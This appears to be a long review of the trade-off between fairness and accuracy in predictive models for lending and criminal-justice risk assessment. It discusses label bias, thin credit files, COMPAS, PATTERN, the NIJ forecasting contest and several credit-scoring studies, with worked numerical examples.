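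With reject inference, the search found models with smaller disparities than the ordinary models and about the same AUC. For every method, testing only on funded applicants understated the disparities. However, the simulation is a favourable test because it drew funding and default from the information in the file, which automatically made the assumption about approved and refused applicants true. The data also contain only about 67 real defaults, of which about 13 would have been in the fifth of the applications used to produce the simulated risks.

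For COMPAS, the search covered simple models that used only age and number of prior offences and whose performance was within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows how much higher the average prediction was for black than for white defendants.

| Defendants compared | Smallest gap found | Largest gap found | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Re-arrested | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
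| Not re-arrested | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any of these models, so at least part of its disparity wasn't necessary for its accuracy. But no model in the set eliminated the gap among people with the same outcome. The audit also treats re-arrest as an accurate measure of reoffending, and the file has no information on defendants who stayed in jail.

### Thin credit files

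Even correct records can contain too little information. Suppose group B's files are so thin that the lender can't tell people in the 0.7 band from people in the 0.3 band. All 600 people in those bands get an estimate of 0.43, which is right on average, and the lender approves only the 100 people in the top band. Group B's true positive rate falls from 46% to 18%, and the lender's profit from the group falls from 250 to 150.

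Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in the US mortgage market, using credit reports on 50 million people linked to property and demographic data. They addressed selective labels in two ways. First, they checked whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, those defaults predicted mortgage defaults well. Second, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in local communities. The extra loans show whether borrowers near the approval cutoff repay.

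VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. Blattner and Nelson found that training a separate model for each group or giving some groups more weight did little to narrow the difference. About half of it was explained by what the credit files contained, such as few loans, short histories or past defaults. Most of the rest was in files with no past default, where groups may differ in how lenders report defaults or in how predictable default is.

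They also built a model of lenders' decisions, in which the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise in the model reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the increase in minority approvals came from applicants who had been inefficiently rejected. These figures depend on the model, which assumes normally distributed risk and leaves out interest rates.

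Blattner and Nelson add that people who can't get credit don't build the records that would help them get it later, so the problem can perpetuate itself. Separate approval thresholds for each group could raise these applicants' approval rate, but a lender would need better information to tell which of them would repay.

### When wrong records reverse the trade-off

Now suppose that group B's files are informative but some of its recorded outcomes are wrong. A loan servicer recorded defaults for 200 borrowers who had repaid, and these errors are spread evenly among the group's 500 recorded defaults. The true chances of repayment in the four bands are then 0.94, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.58, and the true base rate is 70%, the same as in group A.

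| Rule | Accuracy on records | Profit on records | True accuracy | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.6 on recorded scores | 70.0% | 1,000 | 62.8% | 1,140 |
| Equal approval rates of 60% | 68.0% | 800 | 66.8% | 1,240 |
| Threshold of 0.6 on corrected scores | 70.0% | 850 | 68.8% | 1,290 |

According to the records, equal approval rates lower accuracy by 2 points and profit by 200. They actually raise accuracy by 4 points and profit by 100, because the extra borrowers in group B repay 70% of the time, not the recorded 50%. Equal approval rates improve accuracy only if more than 13% of group B's recorded defaults are wrong, and profit only if more than 27% are. Correcting the scores works better than equalizing approvals, which also turns away 100 good prospects in group A.

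Equal opportunity doesn't fully correct the problem, because the lender has to calculate true positive rates from the same faulty records. The rule that gave both groups a recorded true positive rate of 76% approves only 67% of the people in group B who would really repay.

Wick and colleagues tested this idea by simulation. They generated some datasets in which the true outcomes were unrelated to the protected attribute. For others, they used the COMPAS records, treated the re-arrest outcomes as true, and added errors that depended on the protected attribute (label bias). They also dropped some test records so that both groups had the same base rate. They defined fairness as equal selection rates and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

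The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model when tested on the biased outcomes, but they were more accurate when tested on the true ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. Much of this follows from the experiment's design. If the true outcomes satisfy parity and the errors lower one group's recorded outcomes, then requiring parity moves predictions back towards the truth. Wick and colleagues concede that their claim can seem circular, but reply that a fair model needn't be accurate, since random guessing is also fair. When they kept the real difference in base rates, requiring fairness lowered accuracy on the true outcomes unless the label bias was large.

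The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, praised its ideas but found the experiments lacking, and one reviewer objected that they were all synthetic. *ABCFair* (2024) partly answers that objection with a dataset on school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on those labels, but when they were tested on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a benchmark with faulty outcomes can rank methods in the wrong order.

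The type of fault affects which remedy works. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the simulations by Wick and colleagues and found that reweighing corrected selection bias, where the wrong mix of people gets into the data, but not label bias, where recorded outcomes are wrong, such as a repaid loan marked as a default.

### Accuracy on ideal data

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, instead assume that the outcomes are correct and attribute the trade-off to noisier information about the disadvantaged group. In their main results, half of each group is qualified.

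In their example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, and scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate cutoff is 2 for the advantaged group, which wrongly rejects 2.3% of its qualified people, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which wrongly rejects 6.7%. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates, but it accepts 15.9% of the disadvantaged group's unqualified people and raises the group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

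If the disadvantaged group's unqualified people had also averaged 0, a cutoff of 2 would have been both fair and the most accurate. Dutta and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any fair rule that loses accuracy on the real data is optimal on some other, ideal distribution of scores. They acknowledge that this ideal distribution isn't unique, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular one is the true one. An institution that uses the fair cutoff still accepts the 15.9%.

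Their result on collecting data is more useful in practice. New information about a group makes its qualified and unqualified members easier to separate if and only if it helps predict the outcome beyond what the existing data show. In the example, adding a second test on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2 would cut the disadvantaged group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

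Leininger and colleagues also tested fair models on ideal data from 25 simulations of a world where the protected attribute affects nothing. Stronger parity requirements lowered the AUC on the original records and raised it on the ideal ones. The researchers justify this ideal by presuming that differences in base rates come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Equal approval rates have opposite effects on a lender's profit under these two causes. If employers' discrimination lowered group B's incomes, the group's extra defaults really happened, and equal approval rates cost the lender 200. If the servicer made up the extra defaults, equal approval rates earn the lender 100.

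### Telling real differences from faulty records

The opposing view is that some differences in base rates are real, whatever their origin. Groups differ in age, income and wealth, all of which can affect repayment. The trade-off then remains however good the records are, as Zhao and Gordon's bound implies. Wick and colleagues accept this and leave practitioners to judge which assumption fits their data. *Don't Throw it Away!* defines label bias as any statistical relationship between the recorded outcome and the protected attribute, so every difference in recorded base rates counts as bias, even if the difference is real.

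The lender in the loan example can't tell from the records alone whether they are right, because the same 500 recorded defaults could appear with or without servicer errors. But it could check its earnings, since its 300 loans to group B earn 250 if the records are right and 390 if the servicer made errors. It could also lend to 100 randomly chosen people from group B's 0.5 band and track the payments itself. The repayment rate would be about 50% if the records are right and 70% if they are wrong, with a standard error of about 5 points. The experiment would cost the lender 50 at worst.

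Not all such evidence from real lenders points to faulty records. The American platform that Coots and colleagues audited earned less on loans to black borrowers than on loans to other groups. It would have earned more on them if its scores had understated black borrowers' repayment. Blattner and Nelson's simulation kept the estimated group differences in default risk, and at least half of the approval gap remained after they equalized the noise.

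Lenders can check repayments against their bank accounts, but no comparable record exists for crime. Researchers can compare arrests with surveys of victims, or study offences that victims usually report, because arrests for these depend less on patrols than drug arrests do. Neither source covers every crime, so it is harder to determine how much of a racial gap in re-arrest comes from policing than how much of a gap in defaults comes from bookkeeping errors.

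### How lending rules change later scores

Even a correct record describes borrowers as they were before the lender's next decision. In Liu and colleagues' model of what happens afterwards, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. They count a policy as helping a group if the group's average score rises.

Suppose repayment adds 40 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 50. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 56%. The table shows the change in group B's average score if the records in the loan example are right, and if 200 of the recorded defaults are errors.

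| Loans to group B | Records right | Records wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (single threshold) | +5.7 | +8.2 |
| 600 (equal approval rates) | +4.2 | +12.1 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | −5.0 | +13.0 |

Equal approval rates leave group B with lower scores than the profit-maximizing rule would if the records are accurate, because the extra borrowers default too often. If the records are wrong, the extra loans help the group, provided that the servicer records the new payments correctly. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that underestimating a group's scores widens the range of cases in which fairness rules benefit it.

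Liu and colleagues also prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Profit maximization can't lower it, as long as a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's expected score. Equal opportunity can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximization would. They suggest that a lender could instead set a limit on lost profit and, within it, choose the loans that raise the group's scores the most. This requires a good estimate of how each loan would affect the borrower.

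Their model covers a single round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated rounds with credit data on four racial and ethnic groups. Under equal opportunity, both of the groups compared improved. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group for a time, but both groups ended better off. The ranking of the policies depended on the starting conditions.

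Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a lender's trade-off between profit and fairness still holds once its loans change borrowers' chances of repaying. For example, a lender might break even on an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying. If repaying the loan raises that chance to 0.7, the applicant's next loan earns an average profit of 0.5. An applicant who defaults falls below the approval threshold and gets no further loan, so the lender loses nothing more. Approving the first loan therefore has no expected cost now and earns an expected 0.3 later. The same reasoning applies to applicants just below the threshold.

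They prove from this that a lender which gives fairness little or no weight can end up with a policy that is worse for both sides than a fairer one. This holds if fairness means helping the worse-off group and marginal applicants from that group become more valuable to the lender after a loan than after a refusal. If fairness means equalizing the groups, the gain on the worse-off group must also outweigh the loss from refusing marginal applicants in the other. In a simulation using credit scores of black and white Americans, policies with small weights on fairness were worse for both sides than fairer ones.

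The simulation uses assumed values for the size of the score changes, and the comparison includes only the lender's results after the scores have changed. A lender would have to add the cost of the first round, which is small near the threshold but grows with each step towards parity. The result also depends on whether the lender measures profit or accuracy. Accuracy can improve because borrowers default and their scores fall, which makes them easier to classify.

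## Evidence from recidivism and crime prediction

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much more violent crime would result if a court had to treat groups equally by several fairness measures. They used ProPublica's records on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They used their own model instead of COMPAS because it ranked defendants slightly better (AUC 0.75 against 0.73). The model used everything in the file except race, and adding race did not raise the AUC.

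They then imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants, the share with a medium or high COMPAS score. For each fairness measure, they found the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime without changing the number of people in jail. The table compares these results, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, with those from a single threshold for everyone.

| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
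|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Across the whole sample, the court would detain about 1,013 people. Demographic parity would mean jailing about 170 lower-risk white defendants and releasing the same number of higher-risk black defendants.

The single threshold prevents more crime, but it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear which choice is best in any given case. They point out that a court can reduce the harm to both groups by raising the threshold for everyone, or by supervising risky defendants in the community so that a mistaken prediction does less damage.

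The 4% figure depends heavily on treating only prior convictions as a legitimate reason for different detention rates. If every variable in the file counted as legitimate, the requirement would change nothing and the figure would be zero.

### What the Broward County estimate depends on

The 9% is a relative increase, so the number of additional people arrested depends on how much violent crime released defendants commit under the single threshold. If 10% of them would be arrested for a violent crime, that is 236 people, and demographic parity would add about 21. The court would release about 170 defendants whose average risk was 12 percentage points higher than that of the 170 it would detain in their place.

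Because the study fixes the detention rate, the whole effect of the fairness requirements appears as additional crime, whereas a real court could keep crime constant and detain more people. The increase in crime would also differ at other detention rates. Detaining nobody, or everybody, would satisfy all three requirements without adding crime compared with an unconstrained rule at the same rate, and the study reports only one rate between those extremes.

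The sample also probably overstates the share of violent offenders slightly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept everyone arrested for a violent offence within two years, however soon the arrest came, but kept other defendants only if they had spent two full years out of custody. This removed some people who went back to jail for a non-violent offence. It is hard to tell whether this makes the 9% too high or too low.

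Uneven policing is less of a concern here, where the outcome is arrest for a violent offence, than in studies that count any new arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matches the racial mix of offenders that victims report.

### Jail outreach in Kansas

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making predictions fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy in four public programmes, one of them in criminal justice. In that programme, Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to people likely to return to jail, and had room for 500 people in a four-month period. The candidates had a history of mental health needs and had left jail within the past three years. About 12% of them would be booked into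 jail again within a year.

The best ordinary models favoured white people. Among those who did return to jail, the models selected white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than black people. Rodolfa and colleagues corrected this with separate thresholds:

1. Rank the people in each group by risk.
2. Using past records, go down each list and calculate the share of the group's future bookings found so far.
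3. Fill the 500 places so that this share, the true positive rate, is the same in every group.
4. Give each group the same number of places in a later set of people, whose outcomes played no part in the choice.

In the later records, the true positive rates for black and white people were nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people varied more, probably because they made up only about 11% of the candidates.

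The researchers measured the loss by precision, the share of the 500 who did return to jail. In an initial test on one period, precision changed by an average of −0.06 percentage points across all models, or about a third of one person. The other three programmes covered housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and crowdfunding for American teachers. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four.

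### Why one cost looks large and the other negligible

Much of the contrast between the studies comes from the units they use. In the example above, demographic parity in Broward County leads to 21 more violent arrests, because 21 fewer of the 1,013 detainees are people who would have committed a violent crime. The same decision can therefore be reported as 9% more violent crime or as a 2.1-percentage-point loss of precision. That loss is still larger than the Kansas programme's, but the gap between the studies is much smaller than it first seems.

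The two studies also used different fairness criteria. Unlike demographic parity, equal true positive rates allow a group with more future bookings to receive more outreach places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not estimate the loss from requiring equal true positive rates, which could be smaller than the losses they report.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the programme's small number of places also helped. Near the top of a risk ranking, perhaps half of the people will return to jail, so moving 20 places from white to black people moves about 10 correct selections. Further down, where only one person in ten returns, the programme would have to move 100 places for the same effect. The two groups' thresholds would then be further apart, and the last people selected from one group would be much less likely to return to jail than the people turned away from the other.

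This explanation is plausible but unproven. Precision was essentially the same with and without the correction for every number of places the researchers tried. They may not have gone far enough down the list to see a loss. They expect larger losses where a model predicts much worse for one group.

If an institution must use one threshold for everybody, making its selections fairer can substantially reduce the share of re-arrested people it identifies, even when its capacity is limited. Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on COMPAS data by capping the share of people selected at 25% and gradually putting more weight on equal true positive rates. The gap in those rates between black defendants and everyone else narrowed from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, while the share of re-arrested people whom the rule identified fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. A single threshold can't transfer places between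 groups, so the gap narrowed mainly because the rule selected fewer people from both.

Singh and colleagues also report that equalized odds did no better than random selection at the 25% limit. This is probably due to the version of the method they used. The model's predictions carry some information for both groups, and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method can use that information while keeping the error rates equal.

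### Federal supervision

Broward County has only a few thousand usable records. *Using algorithms to address trade-offs inherent in predicting recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2020) uses a larger, matched sample of 67,784 black and white people under federal supervision. All had scores from the PCRA, the tool that federal probation officers use. The paper compares three ways of "debiasing" an algorithm that predicts arrest for a violent crime.

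The three versions ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, even though the correlation between score and race ranged from 0 to 0.21. The choice of version mostly affected whether the groups were closer on positive predictive value or on false positive rates.

Skeem and Lowenkamp found that giving the algorithm access to race could improve calibration and reduce the imbalance in error rates, compared with leaving race out or blinding its effects. This is compatible with the Broward County finding that race did not raise the AUC, because the AUC measures only ranking. In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race also hardly changed the AUC but corrected the estimates for each group. If re-arrest rates differ between groups, an agency still has to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

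Matching usually makes groups more alike than they are in the full population. Closing a gap could therefore reduce accuracy more in an ordinary caseload than in this sample. An agency also can't work out from a 0.01 difference in AUC how many more violent crimes to expect at the threshold it uses.

### The prison tool PATTERN

Federal prisons use a different tool, PATTERN. According to the Department of Justice, the current version, 1.3, took effect in April 2022. The department's reviews found that PATTERN predicted recidivism well in all five racial and ethnic groups examined, but that the same score did not always mean the same risk across groups. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, reported that some general recidivism scales overestimated risk for black, Hispanic and Asian people. Some violent recidivism scales underestimated risk for black people and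 Native American men, relative to white people.

Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022) suggests that one possible reason for such errors is that stable housing might reduce reoffending more among white former prisoners than among black ones. It proposes applying Skeem and Lowenkamp's techniques to PATTERN, but the tool would then need each prisoner's race.

*Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque, 2025) trains a model to minimize the usual prediction loss plus λ × F, where F measures how much re-arrest rates differ by race among people with the same score. A larger λ puts more weight on equal calibration. The paper also requires that a more serious criminal history never lower a person's score and that taking part in rehabilitation programmes never raise it. Without these rules, a model could improve its calibration by lowering scores for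 more serious histories or raising them for rehabilitation.

Calibration within groups improved, but the overall AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77. It fell by 0.02 for Hispanic people and by 0.01 for white and black people, and did not change for Native American or Asian people. These losses are small compared with the existing differences between groups, as PATTERN's AUC was 0.70 for Native American people and 0.84 for Asian people. The effect on error rates would depend on the type of crime. Correcting PATTERN where it overestimates black prisoners' risk lowers their scores and should reduce their false positive rate. But PATTERN underestimates their risk of violence, and correcting this raises their scores, so more of those who would not commit a violent crime will count as high-risk.

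Hester and colleagues add that forcing perfect calibration would produce a model that predicts the average re-arrest rate for everyone, and they call this model perfectly fair. That is true only if the groups have equal re-arrest rates.

### A forecasting contest with a fairness prize

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice held a public contest to predict which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested for a new offence. More than 70 teams entered. They forecast each person's chance of arrest in the first, second and third year, with separate prizes for men and women. Some prizes went to the most accurate forecasts, and others used a score that also penalized racial gaps in false positives:

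fairness score = (1 − MSE) × (1 − |FPR for black people − FPR for white people|).

The MSE is the Brier score, and a false positive is a forecast of 50% or more for someone who is not arrested. The institute focused on false positives because wrongly labelling someone high-risk can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes.

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, found a simple way to do well. They lowered every forecast of 50% or more to just under 50%. Nobody was then predicted to reoffend, so both false positive rates were zero. They tested this and several more serious methods on first-year data for 18,028 people, half of whom they held back for testing. Here are some of the results, from Porter and Mohler (2022), in *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*:

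| Method | MSE | False positive rate, black | False positive rate, white | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.192 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 |
| Penalty for unequal average scores in training | 0.193 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.794 |
| Lower scores for black people above the cutoff | 0.192 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.804 |
| All forecasts held below 50% | 0.192 | 0% | 0% | 0.808 |

Holding forecasts down raises the Brier score (MSE) only slightly because small errors become even smaller when squared. If a person's true chance of arrest is 60%, a forecast just below 50% raises the expected squared error by 0.1², or 0.01. If one person in ten has such a forecast, the overall MSE rises by 0.001. By contrast, the original racial gap of 1.8 points reduces the fairness score by about 0.015.

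This method helped Porter and Mohler's team place first, third and second in the three fairness rounds for women. Wheeler's *New paper* describes a similar choice by another winning team, which biased its forecasts to compete for the fairness prizes. The change raised that team's Brier score by only about 0.001 to 0.002.

Mohler and Porter acknowledge that such forecasts are useless in practice, because a parole agency needs to identify high-risk people to help or supervise them. The contest's cutoff caused this problem. Only about 30% of people were arrested in the first year, so few forecasts would have reached 50% anyway, and a team lost little by eliminating those that did.

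The institute noted that winning entries had much smaller fairness penalties than the average entry and took this as a sign that fairness improves with accuracy. But a team could also get a penalty of zero by flagging nobody, so the winners' results are weak evidence for that conclusion.

The row in which black people above the cutoff get lower scores is more informative. This adjustment reduced the gap from 1.8 to 0.4 points with no visible change in the MSE, and it still flagged some people as high-risk. It is similar to using a separate threshold for black people. The loss of accuracy was small partly because the gap was small to begin with.

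### Combining several methods

Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, tested whether correcting the data, the training and the final predictions together gives better results. They tried 26 methods and combinations on COMPAS records for 5,278 black and white defendants, and on records for 2,885 people released from prison in Catalonia, Spain. The table shows some of their COMPAS results, with gaps in percentage points.

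| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 25.0 | 18.0 |
| Disparate impact remover | 67% | 28.4 | 21.1 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 64% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial training and reject option | 68% | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| Disparate impact remover, adversarial training and equalized odds post-processing | 66% | 3.8 | 0.1 |

The disparate impact remover changes the input data so that each variable is distributed similarly in both groups. On its own, it widened both gaps. Reject option classification changes predictions near the cutoff to favour the disadvantaged group. Combined with adversarial training, it removed most of both gaps with no measured loss of accuracy.

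The three-part combination in the last row lowered accuracy by 2 points, but it nearly eliminated the gap in false positive rates and left a gap of only 0.1 points in true positive rates. The study gives the original gap in true positive rates as 2.5 points, which is probably a misprint. With a false positive gap of 18 points, the gap in positive predictions could reach 25 points only if the true positive rates differed by roughly 24 points.

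Farayola and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that combinations work better than single methods. Adding reweighing to adversarial training and a post-processing step left every published figure unchanged on both datasets. Most of the combinations with very small gaps in error rates ended with equalized odds post-processing, so this step may account for much of the reduction. That would fit Cruz and Hardt's finding that post-processing is hard to outperform.

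On the Catalan data, the same three-part combination reduced the gap in positive predictions from 5.9 to 1.0 points and left accuracy at 72%. Some other combinations raised accuracy to 74%, but these gains could be due to chance, because the test data includes fewer than 900 people and the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points. The researchers also used the same test results to pick the best of many combinations, which tends to overstate how well the chosen ones perform.

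The Catalan accuracies also need a baseline for comparison. Only about 16% of these people returned to prison, so a model that predicted no return for everyone would be right about 84% of the time on the original data. Farayola and colleagues resampled the data to make the two outcomes more balanced, and accuracy on the resampled data doesn't show how often a model would be right about a prison service's actual population.

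### The estimates side by side

The losses in the table below are in different units, and even a small drop in AUC or accuracy can mean a noticeable change in crime.

| Study | Population | Measure equalized | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | 3,377 defendants in Broward County | Demographic parity | 9% more violent crime by released defendants |
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Same | False positive rates | 7% more |
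| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Same | Detention rates, given prior convictions | 4% more |
| Rodolfa and colleagues | People with mental health needs released from jail in Johnson County | True positive rates | Less than 1 point of precision |
| Singh and colleagues | COMPAS defendants, with at most 25% selected | True positive rates, with the gap reduced by 16% | 19% fewer re-arrested people identified |
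| Skeem and Lowenkamp | 67,784 people under federal supervision | Positive predictive value or false positive rates, to varying degrees | AUC of 0.71 to 0.72 in all versions |
| Hester and colleagues | People assessed with PATTERN | Calibration within groups | AUC from 0.78 to 0.77 |
| Porter and Mohler | 18,028 people on parole in Georgia | False positive rates, with the gap reduced from 1.8 to 0.4 points | No visible change in MSE |
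| Farayola and colleagues | 5,278 COMPAS defendants | Positive predictions and both error rates, approximately | Accuracy from 68% to 66% |
| Farayola and colleagues | 2,885 people released from prison in Catalonia | Same | Accuracy unchanged at 72% |

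## Evidence from lending

Unlike courts, lenders can measure the cost of a fairness requirement in money. Hardt and colleagues did this in 2016, in the paper that introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. They used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, along with each person's race (Asian, black, Hispanic or white). They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next 18 to 24 months.

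The imaginary lender breaks even at the score where 82% of people don't default, so a default costs it about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as a repaid loan earns. For the whole population, that score is 620, a common cutoff for prime loans.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Loss compared with the race-blind threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% | None (0.7% gain) |
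| One race-blind threshold | 99.3% | – |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 29.7% |

The most profitable rule set a different threshold for each race because people with the same score defaulted at different rates depending on their race. A single threshold that ignored race earned almost as much. But under that threshold, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify.

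Equalized odds cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default. Equalized odds forbids this because white defaulters would then find it harder to get loans than other defaulters. The lender also becomes more cautious under equalized odds, so good borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

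Equalized odds can be expensive even when one group is small. In the loan example, where the two groups are the same size, equal opportunity costs 18% of profit and equalized odds costs 23%. If group B made up a tenth of the 2,000 applicants, equal opportunity would cost 4%, but equalized odds would still cost 13% because the lender would have to make worse decisions about the other nine tenths.

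Hardt and colleagues chose default on any debt as the outcome partly because it shows the difference between the two measures more clearly. About 18% of people with a score of 620 defaulted on some account, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. The two costs would probably be closer together if the outcome were default on a new loan.

### Profit and age in seven credit datasets

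*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) compared eight fairness methods on seven datasets, ranging from 1,000 German loans to 307,511 records from an online competition. It used age as the protected attribute, comparing borrowers under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of each dataset, with everyone else.

They measured profit per euro lent. They assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent and that a default loses 27.5% on average, so one default cancels the profit from about one repaid loan. A default therefore costs this lender much less than it cost the lender in the 2016 study.

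The table shows average changes compared with a model trained without any fairness method. The error-rate gap combines the differences in false positive and true positive rates.

| Method | Change in profit | Change in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | −4% | −9% |
| Disparate impact remover | −11% | −5% |
| Adversarial training | −14% | −3% |
| Reweighing | −23% | −61% |
| Reject option classification | −31% | −75% |
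| Equalized odds post-processing | −60% | +11% |

The prejudice remover penalizes a model during training for relying on information about the protected attribute. Two other methods, one that recalibrates each group's scores and one that trains the model under a fairness constraint, lowered profit and widened the gap.

Kozodoi and colleagues then took the best results on each dataset and plotted profit against the gap. Getting the gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit, while closing it completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost. However, a gap of 0.2 is an average difference of 20 percentage points, which many people would not consider reasonable.

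The cost of fairness also varied widely between datasets. In the two where under-25s made up 2% and 4% of borrowers, the fairest results earned only about 5% to 10% less profit than the most profitable ones. In a dataset where under-25s made up 11%, the fairest results earned about half as much.

Kozodoi and colleagues consider three fairness criteria and recommend equalized odds. They object to demographic parity because it can lead lenders to approve people who will default, and a default can hurt a borrower more than a refusal. They object to predictive parity because it allows large differences in error rates between groups, and because ordinary models tend to come close to satisfying it anyway.

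They also report a correlation of 0.95 between the approval gap and the error-rate gap, and conclude that a lender needs to track only one of them. Much of this correlation probably comes from their formula, which is

gap = ½ × |(difference in false positive rates) + (difference in true positive rates)|.

A group's approval rate is itself an average of its true positive and false positive rates, weighted by the shares of its members who would repay and who would default, so the two gaps usually move together. Opposite differences can also cancel out in the formula. Suppose a lender approves 10 points fewer of the young people who would repay than of the older ones, and 10 points more of the young people who would default. Its gap is zero, even though it makes worse decisions about young people in both groups.

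Kozodoi and colleagues found that changing how the model trains gave the best balance between profit and fairness, and named the prejudice remover as the best such method. The averages don't clearly support this. Reweighing cost about 0.38% of profit for each 1% of the gap it removed, and the prejudice remover cost 0.45%, although the first reductions in the gap should cost the least. The methods also left gaps of very different sizes, a problem that Cruz and Hardt later identified in many comparisons.

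The poor result for equalized odds post-processing conflicts with Cruz and Hardt's finding that post-processing matched or beat every other method. One likely reason is that the standard version tries to eliminate the gap in error rates between groups completely, and does so by randomly changing some predictions. It also has to estimate separate error rates for people under 25, and the German data include only about 190 of them.

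### Lower thresholds in lower-income areas

A lender can also set thresholds by neighbourhood. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a sample of American credit files from 2000 to 2021. It compared people in lower-income census tracts with everyone else. A tract counts as lower-income if its median income is less than 80% of the wider area's. The files contain no information on race or gender.

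Meursault and colleagues' models predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. With a single threshold, 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income areas qualified for a loan, compared with 91% in other areas. Meursault and colleagues then lowered the threshold in the lower-income areas until the two rates matched. They left the other threshold unchanged, so everyone who had qualified before still qualified.

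Simulated profit is the number of repaid loans minus four times the number of defaults. Closing the gap reduced this profit by about 0.6%, far less than the 6.5% in the 2016 study, although both studies assume similar costs for a default. The initial gap was only 6 points, which probably explains much of the difference.

The next table shows the effect on every 100 people in lower-income areas.

| | Single threshold | Lower threshold |
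|---|---|---|
| Approved, repay | 58.6 | 68.2 |
| Approved, default | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Default rate among approved people | 3.8% | 5.7% |

About 16% of the newly approved people default. If it takes the profit from four repaid loans to cover one default, a lender breaks even at a default rate of 20%, so these extra loans should raise its profit. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% fall in profit. If it takes six, the ratio Meursault and colleagues give for a typical prime credit card portfolio, the extra loans would lose money.

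Meursault and colleagues count the 9.6 additional borrowers who repay as winners and the 1.8 who default as losers. They describe the increase in defaults as a drawback of the policy.

### How better models pay for fairness

Meursault and colleagues compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. XGBoost predicted default better in both kinds of area. A lender using it could therefore approve the same share of good borrowers while approving fewer who would default.

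| Model and rule | Gap in true positive rates | Simulated profit (maximum = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single threshold | 7 points | just under 990 |
| XGBoost, single threshold | about 6 points | 1,000 |
| XGBoost, separate thresholds | 0 points | just under 995 |

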